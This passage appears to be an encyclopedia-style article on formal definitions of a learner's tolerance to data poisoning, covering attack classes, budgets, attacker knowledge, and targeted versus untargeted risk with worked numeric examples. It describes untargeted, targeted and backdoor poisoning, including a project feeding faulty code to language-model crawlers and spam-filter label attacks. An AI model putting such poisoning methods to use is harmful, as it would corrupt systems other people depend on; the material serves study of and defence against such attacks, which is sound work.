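# Formal definitions of a learner's tolerance to data poisoning

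## Learners, losses and poisoned training sets

Data poisoning is the corruption of training data to damage or steer the model trained on it. Attackers can do this because many machine learning systems learn from data that outsiders write, label or upload, and the people who train these systems can seldom check all of it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. A learning algorithm's tolerance to poisoning is the amount of corruption it withstands. Formal definitions express tolerance as a guarantee that no attacker within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of harm.

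Spammers can try to poison a spam filter through user reports. Gmail users can report a message as spam or as not spam, and these reports help train the filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups that reported massive amounts of spam as not spam, hoping to shift the retrained filter's boundary between good and bad mail in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers needed no access to Google's computers, because they could supply false labels through the reports.

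Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's average performance. For example, the Poison Fountain project asks website owners to feed faulty code to the crawlers that collect training data for language models (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Targeted poisoning aims to change the prediction on one test input that the attacker knows in advance, such as the attacker's own loan application. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, but behave normally on inputs without it.

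Real attacks do not always fit one of these descriptions. The Gmail spammers cared about a whole family of messages, which is more than one test input but much less than all mail. Usage of the terms also varies. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, record one usage in which "targeted" means that the attacker wants a particular wrong label and "untargeted" means that any wrong label will do. Here the terms refer to which inputs the attacker cares about, because definitions of tolerance depend on that. Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure itself. What follows covers only data poisoning.

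A targeted attack can require changing very few training labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input and compare the total with a cut-off. In a dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, they found a test image of a 0 that could be attacked by changing just two training labels from 0 to 4. After that change, some linear classifier fits the altered data and classifies the test image as a 4.

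### From a training set to a loss

A training set S is a list of m examples (x, y), possibly with repeats, where x is an input, such as an email, and y is its label, such as "spam". A learner is the whole training procedure, treated as a function that takes S and returns a model, which is itself a function from inputs to outputs. The notation f(S, x) stands for the output on x of the model trained on S. If an attacker turns the clean set S into a poisoned set S', the output becomes f(S', x).

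A learner here is the whole training procedure, so discarding suspicious examples before fitting, or training ten models and combining their predictions by vote, each gives a different learner. A defence against poisoning is therefore also a learner, and the same definitions apply to it. Many learners also use random bits, for example to set the starting weights of a neural network. If the bits are fixed, f(S, x) is again one definite output.

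A loss function turns an output and a correct label into a number that is larger when the output is worse. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the predicted label differs from y and 0 if it matches. Many classifiers compute something finer than a label, and two other common losses use it:

- Hinge loss applies to labels written as −1 and +1 and to a model that outputs a score s, whose sign is the predicted label. The loss is max(0, 1 − y·s). If the correct label is +1, a score of 2 has loss 0, a score of 0.3 has loss 0.7, and a score of −1 has loss 2.
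- Log loss applies to a model that outputs probabilities. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, the loss is −ln p. That comes to about 0.11 for p = 0.9, 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01.

Training procedures usually minimise a loss that varies with the model's score, such as the hinge loss, because the 0-1 loss stays constant until a prediction flips and so gives no direction for improvement. The choice of loss also affects how much damage a poisoning attack appears to do. If an attack lowers the score of a positive example from 2 to 0.3, the hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.7, but the 0-1 loss stays at 0 because the predicted label is still correct.

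To judge a model function as a whole rather than on one example, learning theory assumes that examples come from a probability distribution D. The population loss, or risk, is the expected loss on a fresh example from D. A spam filter that misclassifies 3% of incoming mail has a population 0-1 loss of 0.03. The training loss is the average loss over the training set. It is often a fair guide to the population loss when the data is clean, but it may be no guide after an attack, because a model function can fit the poisoned set S' perfectly and still do badly on D.

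### What learning theory promises on clean data

A hypothesis class is a set of candidate functions, usually the ones the learner chooses from. Suppose each input is a single number, such as the number of links in an email, and the class consists of all rules that predict 1 (spam) if the number is at least some cut-off a, and 0 otherwise. Each value of a gives one hypothesis.

The VC dimension d measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules have d = 1, because they can give a single input either label but cannot label the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0. Rules that predict 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have d = 2, because they can label two inputs in all four ways but cannot label three inputs 1, 0, 1 in order of size.

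In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which defines success for a learner. The learner receives m examples drawn independently from D, where both D and the right hypothesis are unknown. It PAC learns a class if, for every error level ε and failure probability δ between 0 and 1, some number of examples is enough to bring the population loss to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work for every D that the setting allows. The smallest such number is the learner's sample complexity. For problems with two labels, a class is PAC learnable when its VC dimension is finite, under some technical conditions, and richer classes need more examples.

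Settings also differ in which distributions they allow. In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in the class has zero population loss, so some cut-off on the number of links would have to separate spam from other mail without error. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and requires only that the learner's population loss be within ε of the lowest in the class. If the best cut-off misclassifies 4% of mail, the learner's loss must be at most 0.04 + ε.

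A very simple learner, here called the leftmost learner, meets the realizable standard for cut-off rules. It uses the smallest training input labelled 1 as its cut-off, or always predicts 0 if there is none. It can be wrong only on inputs between the true cut-off and its own. Its loss exceeds ε only if all m examples miss a stretch of inputs that has probability at least ε, and the chance of that is at most (1 − ε)^m. With 90 examples, the chance of a loss above 5% is below 1%.

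A single poisoned example can ruin this guarantee, which assumes that every training example comes from D with its correct label. If an attacker relabels one email with no links as spam, the leftmost learner sets its cut-off to 0 and classifies all mail as spam.

### Why robustness belongs to the learner

The model function that the leftmost learner returns from clean data does not show the weakness just described. Let the training inputs be the numbers 1 to 10, with label 0 for 1 to 5 and label 1 for 6 to 10. The leftmost learner returns the cut-off 6. A second learner, which tries each training input as a cut-off and keeps the one with the fewest training errors, also returns 6, so the two model functions are identical.

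Then an attacker changes the label of input 1 from 0 to 1. The leftmost learner now returns the cut-off 1, predicts 1 everywhere, and is wrong on five of the ten inputs. The fewest-errors learner still returns 6, because that cut-off makes one training error and a cut-off of 1 would make four. Both learners returned the same model function before the attack, but the attack changed only the leftmost learner's function.

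An attacker who targets a finished model alters the test input x and leaves the model function unchanged, so we can ask how much alteration that function withstands. A poisoner acts before the model function exists. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define both loss under attack and robustness for a learner rather than for a hypothesis, because a learner given changed data will often return a new hypothesis. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) likewise presents a method for certifying a model together with its training algorithm.

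Gupta and colleagues go another way, and their definition shows what is lost when the learner drops out. They assume an attacker who knows the hypothesis class but not the training procedure. Their robustness is the smallest number of label changes after which some hypothesis in the class fits every training label and also gives the test input the label that the attacker wants. This is useful when nobody outside a company knows how it trains its model. But the number need not be right for a given learner. In the ten-number example, take 3.5 as the test input and 1 as the label the attacker wants. The count is two, since a cut-off at or below 3.5 fits the data only after inputs 4 and 5 have both become 1s. Against the leftmost learner one change is enough. (In fairness, Gupta and colleagues have in mind a victim who minimises a training loss, and the leftmost learner stops doing so once no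 cut-off fits the data.)

### Why a guarantee must cover every attacker

An even simpler learner shows why testing cannot replace a guarantee. Suppose there are 100 training examples, all of the same input x, as if 100 people had each judged the same email. Seventy are labeled 1 and thirty are labeled 0. The learner predicts the majority label, and a tie goes to 0. On the clean set S it predicts f(S, x) = 1, which is the correct label, so the 0-1 loss is 0. The set is called clean because no attacker has touched it, even though thirty of its labels are wrong.

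An attacker who changes 25 labels can make this learner predict 0 by flipping only 1s, which leaves 45 examples labelled 1 and 55 labelled 0. A defender who tests the learner by flipping 25 labels at random may be falsely reassured. On average, 17.5 of those labels were 1s and 7.5 were 0s, so about 60 examples are still labelled 1 after the flips, and the learner nearly always still predicts 1.

Though run properly, the random test showed only whether that particular attack succeeds. A guarantee covers every poisoned set S' that an attacker could produce within the stated limits (which changes the attacker may make, and how many), and means that the loss stays below a stated level on all of them. A single set on which the loss reaches that level refutes the guarantee, and failed attacks prove it only if they cover every possible set. For random noise, a statement about the typical case might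 be enough, but an attacker can choose the worst case. Defences that their designers had tested only against known attacks have later failed against attacks built to get around them, and Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, warned that such tests may give a false sense of security.

A guarantee that covers every poisoned set within the limits also holds regardless of how much the attacker knows. *Abstract Gradient Training* assumes an attacker who knows the model architecture, the starting weights, the data and the training settings. Few real attackers know that much, but whatever a less informed attacker submits is still one of the poisoned sets within the limits, so the guarantee still applies. However, it may be pessimistic about the attackers a system will actually meet.

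Trying every possibility is rarely feasible, since there are about 2.4 × 10^23 ways to choose 25 examples out of 100, and a real training set is far larger. A guarantee therefore needs a proof that uses something about how the learner works. Such a proof is easy for the majority learner because its prediction depends only on the number of 1s and 0s in the training set. An attacker who may flip a fixed number of labels can therefore do no better than to flip only 1s.

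## Which attackers a guarantee covers

The attacker in the majority example could only flip labels. An attacker who can also delete or insert examples may need a different number of changes, so "every attacker" in a guarantee means every attacker in a stated class. An attack class lists the kinds of change the attacker may make to the training data, and a budget b limits the number of changes. Definitions also differ in what the attacker knows, which can matter as much as the budget.

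### Attack classes and how they count changes

Gao and colleagues define five classes, each with a budget b:

- Replace: the attacker exchanges up to b examples for any others, so the training set keeps its size.
- Flip: the attacker changes the labels of up to b examples and leaves the inputs alone.
- Add: the attacker inserts up to b examples of any kind.
- Remove: the attacker deletes up to b examples.
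- Add-or-remove: the attacker deletes up to b examples and then inserts up to b.

None of these classes includes attackers who alter the test input, as backdoor attacks do. All of them let the attacker reorder the poisoned set without this counting as a change, which matters if the learner treats examples differently by position. Suppose a learner predicts the majority label among the first 50 of the earlier 100 examples of one input, 70 with label 1 and 30 with label 0. If an attacker moves the thirty 0s to the front, the first 50 contain thirty 0s and twenty 1s, so the prediction changes to 0 even though every example is intact.

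The ordinary majority learner counts all the labels, so their order doesn't affect its prediction. On the clean set the 1s lead by 40, and a tie goes to 0, so the learner predicts 0 once that lead is gone. Flipping a 1 to a 0 cuts the lead by two, while inserting a 0 or deleting a 1 cuts it by one.

| Attack class | Lead lost per unit of budget | Smallest budget that changes the prediction | 1s and 0s after the attack |
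|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 2 | 20 | 50 and 50 |
| Replace | 2 | 20 | 50 and 50 |
| Add | 1 | 40 | 70 and 70 |
| Remove | 1 | 40 | 30 and 30 |
| Add-or-remove | 2 | 20 | 50 and 50 |

The last row depends on how changes are counted. Gao and colleagues allow b deletions and b insertions together, so one unit of budget covers one of each. Many papers instead use the symmetric distance between training sets, which Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, define as the smallest number of insertions and removals that turn one set into the other. A replacement then counts as 2, one removal plus one insertion. The attacker needs a budget of 40 under this rule, whatever mixture of changes they choose, because each unit cuts the lead by exactly one. Two papers could therefore correctly report different tolerances for the same learner, 19 under the first convention and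 39 under the second.

Stating the amount of poisoning as a percentage involves a similar choice, that of the denominator. If an attacker adds 40 examples to a clean set of 100, the added examples equal 40% of the clean set but make up 29% of the 140 examples that the learner receives.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe attack classes by giving each possible change to an example a weight. The weight is zero for leaving the example alone and infinite for a forbidden change, and the attacker's changes may have an average weight of at most 1 per training example. If every change has weight 1/η, the attacker can replace a share η of the training set. With η = 0.2, each change has weight 5, so the attacker can replace 20 of 100 examples. Giving any change to an input infinite weight leaves only label flips. Raising a weight never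 allows new attacks, so a guarantee against 20 replacements also covers 20 flips, but a guarantee against flips may fail against replacements.

A class of attackers can also limit the content of the poison. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker may insert any number of examples, each with its correct label. The paper restricts the definition to the realizable setting, because it is unclear what a clean label would be in the agnostic one. The leftmost learner, which sets its cut-off at the smallest training input labelled 1, tolerates any number of clean-label additions, because they can only move its cut-off down towards the true one. It tolerates almost no label flips, since a single input falsely labelled 1 can move the cut-off far below the true one.

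### Random positions and chosen positions

Learning theorists described attackers of this kind two decades before the first known poisoning attack. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) introduced the malicious noise model, in which the attacker gains control of each training example independently with probability η and may replace it with anything. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced the nasty noise model, in which the attacker sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt. The number of corrupted examples is still random. It follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability η, so it varies around ηm. The replace class of Gao and colleagues is essentially nasty noise with a fixed cap on the number of corrupted examples and a known test input.

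The majority learner shows how much an attacker gains by choosing which examples to corrupt. With η = 0.2, a nasty attacker corrupts about 20 examples, all of them 1s, which leaves about 50 examples with each label. A malicious attacker also gets about 20 examples, but on average six of them are already 0s. Turning the other fourteen into 0s leaves 56 examples labelled 1, so the learner usually still predicts 1. The malicious attacker needs a rate of about 29% to reach a tie. The forty additions made up the same share of the poisoned set, because in both cases the attacker cannot choose which clean examples remain.

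A learner that tolerates nasty noise also tolerates malicious noise at the same rate. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, asked how far the converse holds. With unlimited computing time the two models differ little, because in both a learner can search the whole hypothesis class for the hypothesis that agrees with the most training examples. The question therefore concerns efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the learner must succeed on every distribution, the two models are equivalent, because an efficient learner for malicious noise can be converted into one for nasty noise at the same rate, with a somewhat larger error.

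The equivalence fails when the learner only has to succeed on one fixed distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there is a class that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy on it under nasty noise at rate η/1,000. Such a class exists for any factor, not only 1,000.

The learner in this separation exploits contradictions. If an input appears with both labels in a realizable problem, the attacker must have made at least one of the two examples, which reveals something about the attack. A nasty attacker can avoid creating a contradiction by overwriting the original example. Blanc and colleagues also study learners that ignore contradictory pairs, meaning that adding the same input once with each label never changes their output. For these learners the gap is at most a factor of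 about two, because tolerance to malicious noise at rate η gives an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at rate cη, for any fixed c < 1/2. The majority learner is one example, and it shows why the factor is two. Adding a 0 cancels an existing 1, just as deleting the 1 would, so replacing a 1 with a 0 has the same effect as adding two 0s.

### One learner against all attackers

A tolerance guarantee means that one learner withstands every attacker in the class. It is much easier to show that for every attacker there is a learner that withstands it, because the defender can then choose the learner after the attack is known. The two statements differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every".

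Suppose attacker A always turns 20 1s into 0s, and attacker B always turns 20 0s into 1s. A learner built for attacker A can recover the clean counts exactly by adding 20 to the number of 1s and subtracting 20 from the number of 0s, and then take the majority. A learner built for attacker B does the reverse and is just as good. Now suppose the training set contains 50 1s and 50 0s. Attacker A could have produced it from a clean set of 70 1s and 30 0s, where the correct label is 1, and attacker B from a clean set of 30 1s and 70 0s, where it is 0. A learner that sees only the poisoned set has to give the same answer in both cases, so it fails against one of the attackers. Random guessing does not help much, since it is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. A defence tuned to a known attack can likewise fail against a different one.

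The definition of learnability under attack that Gao and colleagues use is PAC learning in the realizable setting, except that the loss under the worst attack on each test example must be at most ε. This guarantee is strong because the learner is chosen first and the attacker, chosen last, may tailor the attack to everything chosen before. An impossibility result has to show that for every learner, some distribution and some attacker defeat it.

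"The worst attack" has two readings, and they agree when the attacker knows everything. An attacker is a rule that looks at the situation and outputs a poisoned set. Fix the clean set S, the test example (x, y) and the learner's random bits. Then

sup over attackers A of loss(f(A(S), x), y) = sup over reachable sets S' of loss(f(S', x), y),

where "sup" is the supremum, the least upper bound, and a set is reachable if the class and budget allow the attacker to turn S into it. The left side cannot be larger, because in a fixed situation each attacker produces just one reachable set. It cannot be smaller either, because for each reachable set there is an attacker who submits exactly that set in this situation. A guarantee can therefore leave strategies out altogether and range over training sets, as the certificates for real learners do.

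The equality holds because the situation is fixed before the attacker chooses. An attacker who doesn't know some part of the situation must submit the same poisoned set in several different situations, so the worst case is the set with the highest average loss across them. This average cannot exceed the average of the separate worst cases, and may be well below it. For each piece of knowledge an attacker might have, the question is how large this gap is.

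### What the attacker knows

Blum and colleagues give an example in which an attack's success depends almost entirely on knowing the test input. Each hypothesis is an interval between 0 and 1 that assigns label 1 to inputs inside it and 0 to inputs outside. The true label of every input is 0. The learner returns the longest open interval consistent with the training data, which here is the longest gap between training inputs. A clean-label attacker who knows the test input adds training points correctly labelled 0 to the other gaps until the gap around the test input is the longest, so the learner predicts 1 there. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, this works on practically every test input, and the loss under targeted attack is 1.

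An attacker who does not know the test input can put the false interval in only one place. With many training examples, that place covers a small share of the inputs, so the average error stays low. The effect of an attack also depends on the learner. A clean-label attack does not increase the error of a learner that returns the shortest closed interval containing all the training inputs labelled 1, or no interval if there are none. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) also mentions an intermediate model, subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker knows only which part of the population the test input comes from. This model fits the Gmail spammers fairly well.

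*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) compares a data-oblivious attacker, who must submit the poison before the clean training set is drawn, with a data-aware attacker, who sees that set first. Both know the learner and the distribution of the data, and both may add k examples of limited size. The learner is LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes the size of its weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. It selects the features with non-zero weights, for example the genes that appear to predict a disease. The attacker wins if the poison changes the selection.

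Deng and colleagues proved that a data-aware attacker can be far more likely to succeed than a data-oblivious one. For any k and any two probabilities, such as 1% and 99%, there is a problem on which LASSO very probably finds the right features in clean data, no data-oblivious attacker succeeds with a probability above 1%, and some data-aware attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 99%. The proof uses a very large number of irrelevant features. In any training set, at least one of them will by chance be so unstable that k poisoned examples can push it into the selection. A data-aware attacker can find that feature and attack it, while a data-oblivious attacker has to guess which one it will be, because the limit on the size of the poisoned examples prevents an attack on all features at once.

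In experiments, Deng and colleagues also gave the attacker a random part of the clean data. On two noisy sets of gene measurements, the attacker could not identify the most unstable feature even with half of the data. On images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, the number of poisoned examples needed fell faster as the attacker saw more of the clean data.

Blanc and Gregory Valiant show that keeping training data secret is a weaker defence than these results suggest. Their oblivious attacker shifts the distribution before the sample is drawn, while their adaptive attacker changes the sample under the same limits. Any learner that handles the oblivious attacker with n examples can also handle the adaptive one if it runs on n examples picked at random from a much larger corrupted sample. Blanc and Valiant proved that its results are then almost the same as under the oblivious attacker.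 The larger sample needs on the order of n⁴ examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on how closely the results must match and on the logarithm of the number of ways to change an example.

The adaptive attacker sees the whole sample but not the random bits that determine which n examples the learner will use. The separation for LASSO is consistent with this because it holds for one learner at one sample size, and Blanc and Valiant change both. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. To estimate how many of M possible values a uniform distribution uses, a learner needs on the order of √M examples (up to logarithmic factors) if an oblivious attacker removes data, and on the order of M if an adaptive attacker does. Blanc and Valiant also cite a later result about a task on an infinite domain, which a learner can solve with finitely many examples if an oblivious attacker adds data,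 but not if an adaptive attacker does.

A learner's randomness is public if the attacker sees the random bits before acting, and private otherwise. Gao and colleagues use public randomness by default and call attackers who face private randomness "weak".

Suppose the 100 examples of the majority problem are split into two halves, each with thirty-five 1s and fifteen 0s, and, for simplicity, that the attacker can flip labels but not reorder examples. The learner tosses a coin to select a half and predicts its majority label. With a budget of 10 and public randomness, the attacker sees which half was selected, flips ten 1s in it, leaving 25 of each label, and always wins. With private randomness, the attacker has to choose a half without knowing which one the learner selected, and the expected loss is 1/2.

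Public randomness can help a learner even though its behaviour is fixed once the bits are known, because the data distribution is chosen without knowledge of those bits. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that, for problems with two labels, for every learner there is a second learner whose expected loss under public randomness is no higher than the first learner's expected loss under private randomness. This holds for every distribution, sample size and budget.

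Let p(S, x) be the probability, over the random bits, that the first learner predicts 1 on x after training on S. The second learner draws a single number r uniformly from [0, 1] and predicts 1 exactly when r ≤ p(S, x). On any one training set, it predicts 1 with the same probability as the first learner, but the joint distribution of its predictions across training sets can differ because they all depend on the same r. Probability theorists call this a coupling.

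Suppose the correct label is 1. The attacker wants r to exceed p(S', x), so the best choice is always the reachable set S' with the smallest p, and seeing r no longer helps. In the example with two halves, p is 1 on the clean data, and ten flips in either half lower it to 1/2. With a budget of 10, an attacker who knows r can therefore make the second learner err only when r is above 1/2, so the expected loss is back to 1/2.

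The theorem's second learner may return a model function from outside the hypothesis class, even if the first learner never did. The equality also holds only on average over r, so an attacker who sees an unlucky r knows in advance that the attack will work.

A guarantee defined as a supremum over training sets covers attackers with unlimited computing power, because it ignores how hard the worst training set is to find. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, also gave their attacker unbounded computing power, along with access to the full history of the learner's computation. One could instead define tolerance only against attackers with limited computing time. However, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found polynomial-time attacks strong enough that this limit does not necessarily protect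 the learner.

### Budgets in time and attackers who react

Limiting the number of poisoned examples is a poor way to bound an attack when adding more takes little effort. Someone who can post one false page can usually post a thousand, and one person can open many accounts. Wang and Feizi therefore measure an attack by time. They assume that every example carries a date and that attackers cannot backdate their own examples, though they can hold back someone else's upload and submit it later.

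Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If the attacker is active in September and October and collection ends in December, the earliness is four months and the duration is two. A learner is temporally robust on a test input if its prediction stays correct under every attack whose earliness or duration is within a given limit, no matter how many examples the attacker inserts or removes.

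Wang and Feizi tested a defense against data poisoning on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which a model had to sort into 41 categories. Their learner trains one classifier on each month's headlines and predicts by a vote of the latest 24. An attack that began within the last eight months can affect only the last eight classifiers. If 13 of the 16 older ones vote for the right category and 3 for a rival, eight poisoned votes can raise the rival's total to 11 at most, so the prediction stays correct. Without an attack, a model could classify about 54% of the headlines correctly. For a sizable share of those, the prediction was provably robust to attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

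Unlike a limit on the number of bad examples, a limit on an attack's duration can exclude an attacker who plants only a few examples over a long period, such as one a month for three years, or 36 in total. Wang and Feizi note that a definition can limit both the time and the number.

These attackers still poison a dataset before training begins. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that updates its parameters after every new example, such as a model that keeps learning from user feedback. Their attacker watches the parameters change and picks each poisoned example in response. If the clean examples are fixed in advance and the attacker can make at most b changes, a guarantee over all reachable training sets already covers this attacker, provided that the guarantee allows for public randomness. But an endless stream has no final training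 set, and a fixed limit on the number of changes does not suit it. Bose and colleagues instead assume that each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability η, much as in malicious noise, and bound the long-run average loss.

Their bound uses a helper function λ that assigns a number to every possible parameter value θ. For each θ and each permitted poisoned example, compute

loss(θ) + (expected λ after the next update) − λ(θ).

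The maximum of this expression is an upper bound on the average loss that any reacting attacker can cause. The two λ terms measure the expected change in λ in one step. Once the process reaches a steady state, these changes average to zero and only the loss remains.

For example, suppose a learner keeps a running estimate θ of a mean, and each update moves θ a tenth of the way towards the new example. The clean data have mean 0. The attacker supplies 5% of the examples, none above 10, and tries to push θ up. Let the loss be θ and choose λ(θ) = 10θ. The expected change in λ is then the mean of the next example minus θ. Adding the loss θ leaves the mean of the next example, which is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The long-run average of θ therefore cannot exceed 0.5, however the attacker reacts. The method gives a valid bound for any λ, but a badly chosen λ makes the bound useless, and finding a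 good one is the hard part. Bose and colleagues found good choices for the squared error of an estimated mean and for linear classifiers, and left other learners to future work.

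## How a loss and a threshold define tolerance

An attack class and a budget determine which poisoned sets an attacker can produce. A definition of tolerance also needs a loss function, which measures the damage from each of those sets, and a loss threshold τ, the level of damage at which the attack counts as a success.

### The worst loss an attacker can cause

In the earlier example, one email has 100 judgements, 70 with label 1 and 30 with label 0, and the correct label is 1. If the learner now outputs the share of 1s as its estimate of the probability that the label is 1, it outputs 0.7 on the clean set, and its log loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. An attacker who may flip up to b labels does the most damage by flipping only 1s, so the worst loss is −ln((70 − b)/100). This is about 0.51 for ten flips, 0.69 for twenty and 1.20 for forty.

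Gao and colleagues define this worst loss for any learner. Fix a training set S, the learner's random bits r, a test example (x, y) and an attack class. Let A_b(S) be the collection of sets reachable from S with budget b, and let f_r be the learner with its random bits fixed at r. The targeted poisoning loss is

L_b(S, r, x, y) = sup over S' in A_b(S) of loss(f_r(S', x), y).

The average of this loss over test examples drawn from D is the targeted poisoning risk. A test example is τ-vulnerable at budget b if L_b is at least τ, and its robustness is the smallest budget at which that happens:

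Rob_τ(S, r, x, y) = the smallest b with L_b(S, r, x, y) ≥ τ.

If no budget is enough, the robustness is infinite. The learner that outputs the share of 1s has robustness 34 at τ = 1, because 33 flips bring its loss to 0.99 and 34 bring it to 1.02. At τ = 0.3 its robustness is 0, because its loss on clean data already exceeds 0.3.

The 0-1 loss on one example is either 0 or 1, so every τ above 0 and up to 1 gives the same robustness. Gao and colleagues set τ = 1. Robustness is then the number of changes needed to make the prediction wrong, or 0 if it is wrong from the start. For the majority learner on the same 100 labels, it is 20 flips.

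### Loss below the threshold, robustness above the budget

The worst loss at budget b is below τ exactly when the robustness exceeds b, provided that every poisoned set available to the attacker at one budget is also available at any larger budget. The robustness is the smallest budget at which the worst loss reaches τ, so if it exceeds b, the loss at b is below τ. Conversely, if the worst loss at b is below τ, it is also below τ at every smaller budget, because a smaller budget gives the attacker no new poisoned sets. The robustness must therefore exceed b.

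This second half of the argument fails if the attacker must make exactly b changes. Suppose a learner predicts 1 if the training set contains an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The training set has 70 1s, and the correct prediction is 1. One flip makes the number of 1s odd and the prediction wrong, so the robustness is 1. But exactly two flips always leave an even number of 1s, so the loss at b = 2 is 0 even though the robustness does not exceed 2. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by defining attack classes that allow up to b changes.

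Against more ordinary learners, an attacker often does no worse by using the whole budget. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who add examples from a permitted set to a linear classifier's training data. They proved, for an idealised version with unlimited data, that at least one of the strongest attacks uses the full budget if the permitted set includes everything the clean distribution can produce. The attacker can fill the spare budget with ordinary examples, plus enough extra poison to keep the proportions the same. If the victim filters the data, the permitted set may not meet this condition, because filters also reject some clean examples.

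Robustness is the smallest budget with which an attack succeeds, so the largest budget that a learner tolerates is one less. The majority learner has robustness 20 and tolerates 19 flips. Gupta and colleagues report the smallest successful number and note that some authors prefer the largest safe one, so two papers may correctly give 20 and 19 for the same learner. A single definition can also mix the two conventions. Gao and colleagues consider a certifying learner, which attaches a certificate b to a prediction. They describe b as a budget that cannot change the prediction, but their formal condition requires only that the robustness be at least b. A certificate of 20 for the majority learner meets that condition, even though 20 flips can change the prediction.

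Other off-by-one errors come from boundary cases:

- At τ = ln 2, the learner that outputs the share of 1s has robustness 20, because twenty flips bring its loss to exactly ln 2. If an attack had to exceed the threshold instead of reaching it, the answer would be 21.
- A budget stated as a fraction may amount to less than one example. With η = 0.5% and 100 training examples, the attacker can change nothing. Chornomaz and colleagues point out that with fewer than 1/η examples the problem reduces to ordinary learning without an attacker.
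- If poisoned inputs can take any real value, the losses that attacks cause may come ever closer to τ without reaching it. The supremum then equals τ, so the example counts as vulnerable although no single poisoned set brings the loss to τ. This cannot happen with the 0-1 loss.

### One known input or all inputs at once

A targeted attacker can prepare a different poisoned set for each test input, while an untargeted attacker has to find one set that does damage on average. The two kinds of risk therefore take the same steps in a different order:

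targeted risk = average over test examples of (the worst loss over poisoned sets)

untargeted risk = worst case over poisoned sets of (the average loss over test examples)

The targeted risk is at least as large as the other, because no single poisoned set can cause a higher loss on an input than the worst set for that input.

Targeted and untargeted errors can differ widely. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, the training set contains one correctly labelled example of each, and the learner memorises these labels and repeats them. An attacker who flips one label makes the learner wrong on one input, so the untargeted error is 1%. An attacker who knows the test input can flip its label, whichever input it is, so the targeted error is 100%. Subpopulation poisoning falls in between. If the inputs form ten groups of ten and the attacker knows only which group the test input belongs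 to, one flip causes a 10% error within that group.

At a threshold of 10%, this learner tolerates nine flips from an untargeted attacker and none from a targeted one. Reporting that it "tolerates 9% poisoning" would be accurate for average loss but would badly mislead anyone an attacker might target.

Better learners can show the same gap between untargeted and targeted error. Gao and colleagues consider an attacker who can change one training example in a thousand. In the realizable setting, some learner keeps the untargeted error on the order of 0.1%. But for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, any learner that meets the PAC standard on clean data has a targeted error close to 100% on some distribution, given enough training examples.

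The inequality between the two risks is also useful for calculation. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) bounds the worst average loss over a test set by bounding the worst loss on each test input and averaging the results. This gives a valid guarantee, but it may be very pessimistic. For the memorising learner, it would turn a true error of 1% into a bound of 100%. The paper also uses "targeted" for an attack in which one poisoned set is used against a whole test set, which can confuse readers who compare papers. This matches the meaning in other papers when there is only one test input.

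Gao and colleagues proved that the targeted risk and the robustness of individual examples carry the same information when the loss is 0-1. The risk at budget b is the share of test examples whose robustness is at most b. Suppose four equally likely test inputs have robustness 0, 2, 5 and 5. The targeted risk is 25% at budgets 0 and 1, 50% at budgets 2 to 4, and 100% from 5 on. The average robustness can be computed from the risk by summing the share of inputs still safe, which is one minus the risk, over all budgets starting from 0. In this example the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, which is the mean of 0, 2, 5 and 5.

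The mean alone is a poor summary, though. Four inputs with robustness 3 each have the same mean, and their risk is zero up to a budget of 2. For losses with more than two values, the risk depends on the robustness at every threshold:

targeted risk at budget b = ∫ Pr[Rob_τ ≤ b] dτ, with τ running from 0 to infinity.

### Where to put the threshold

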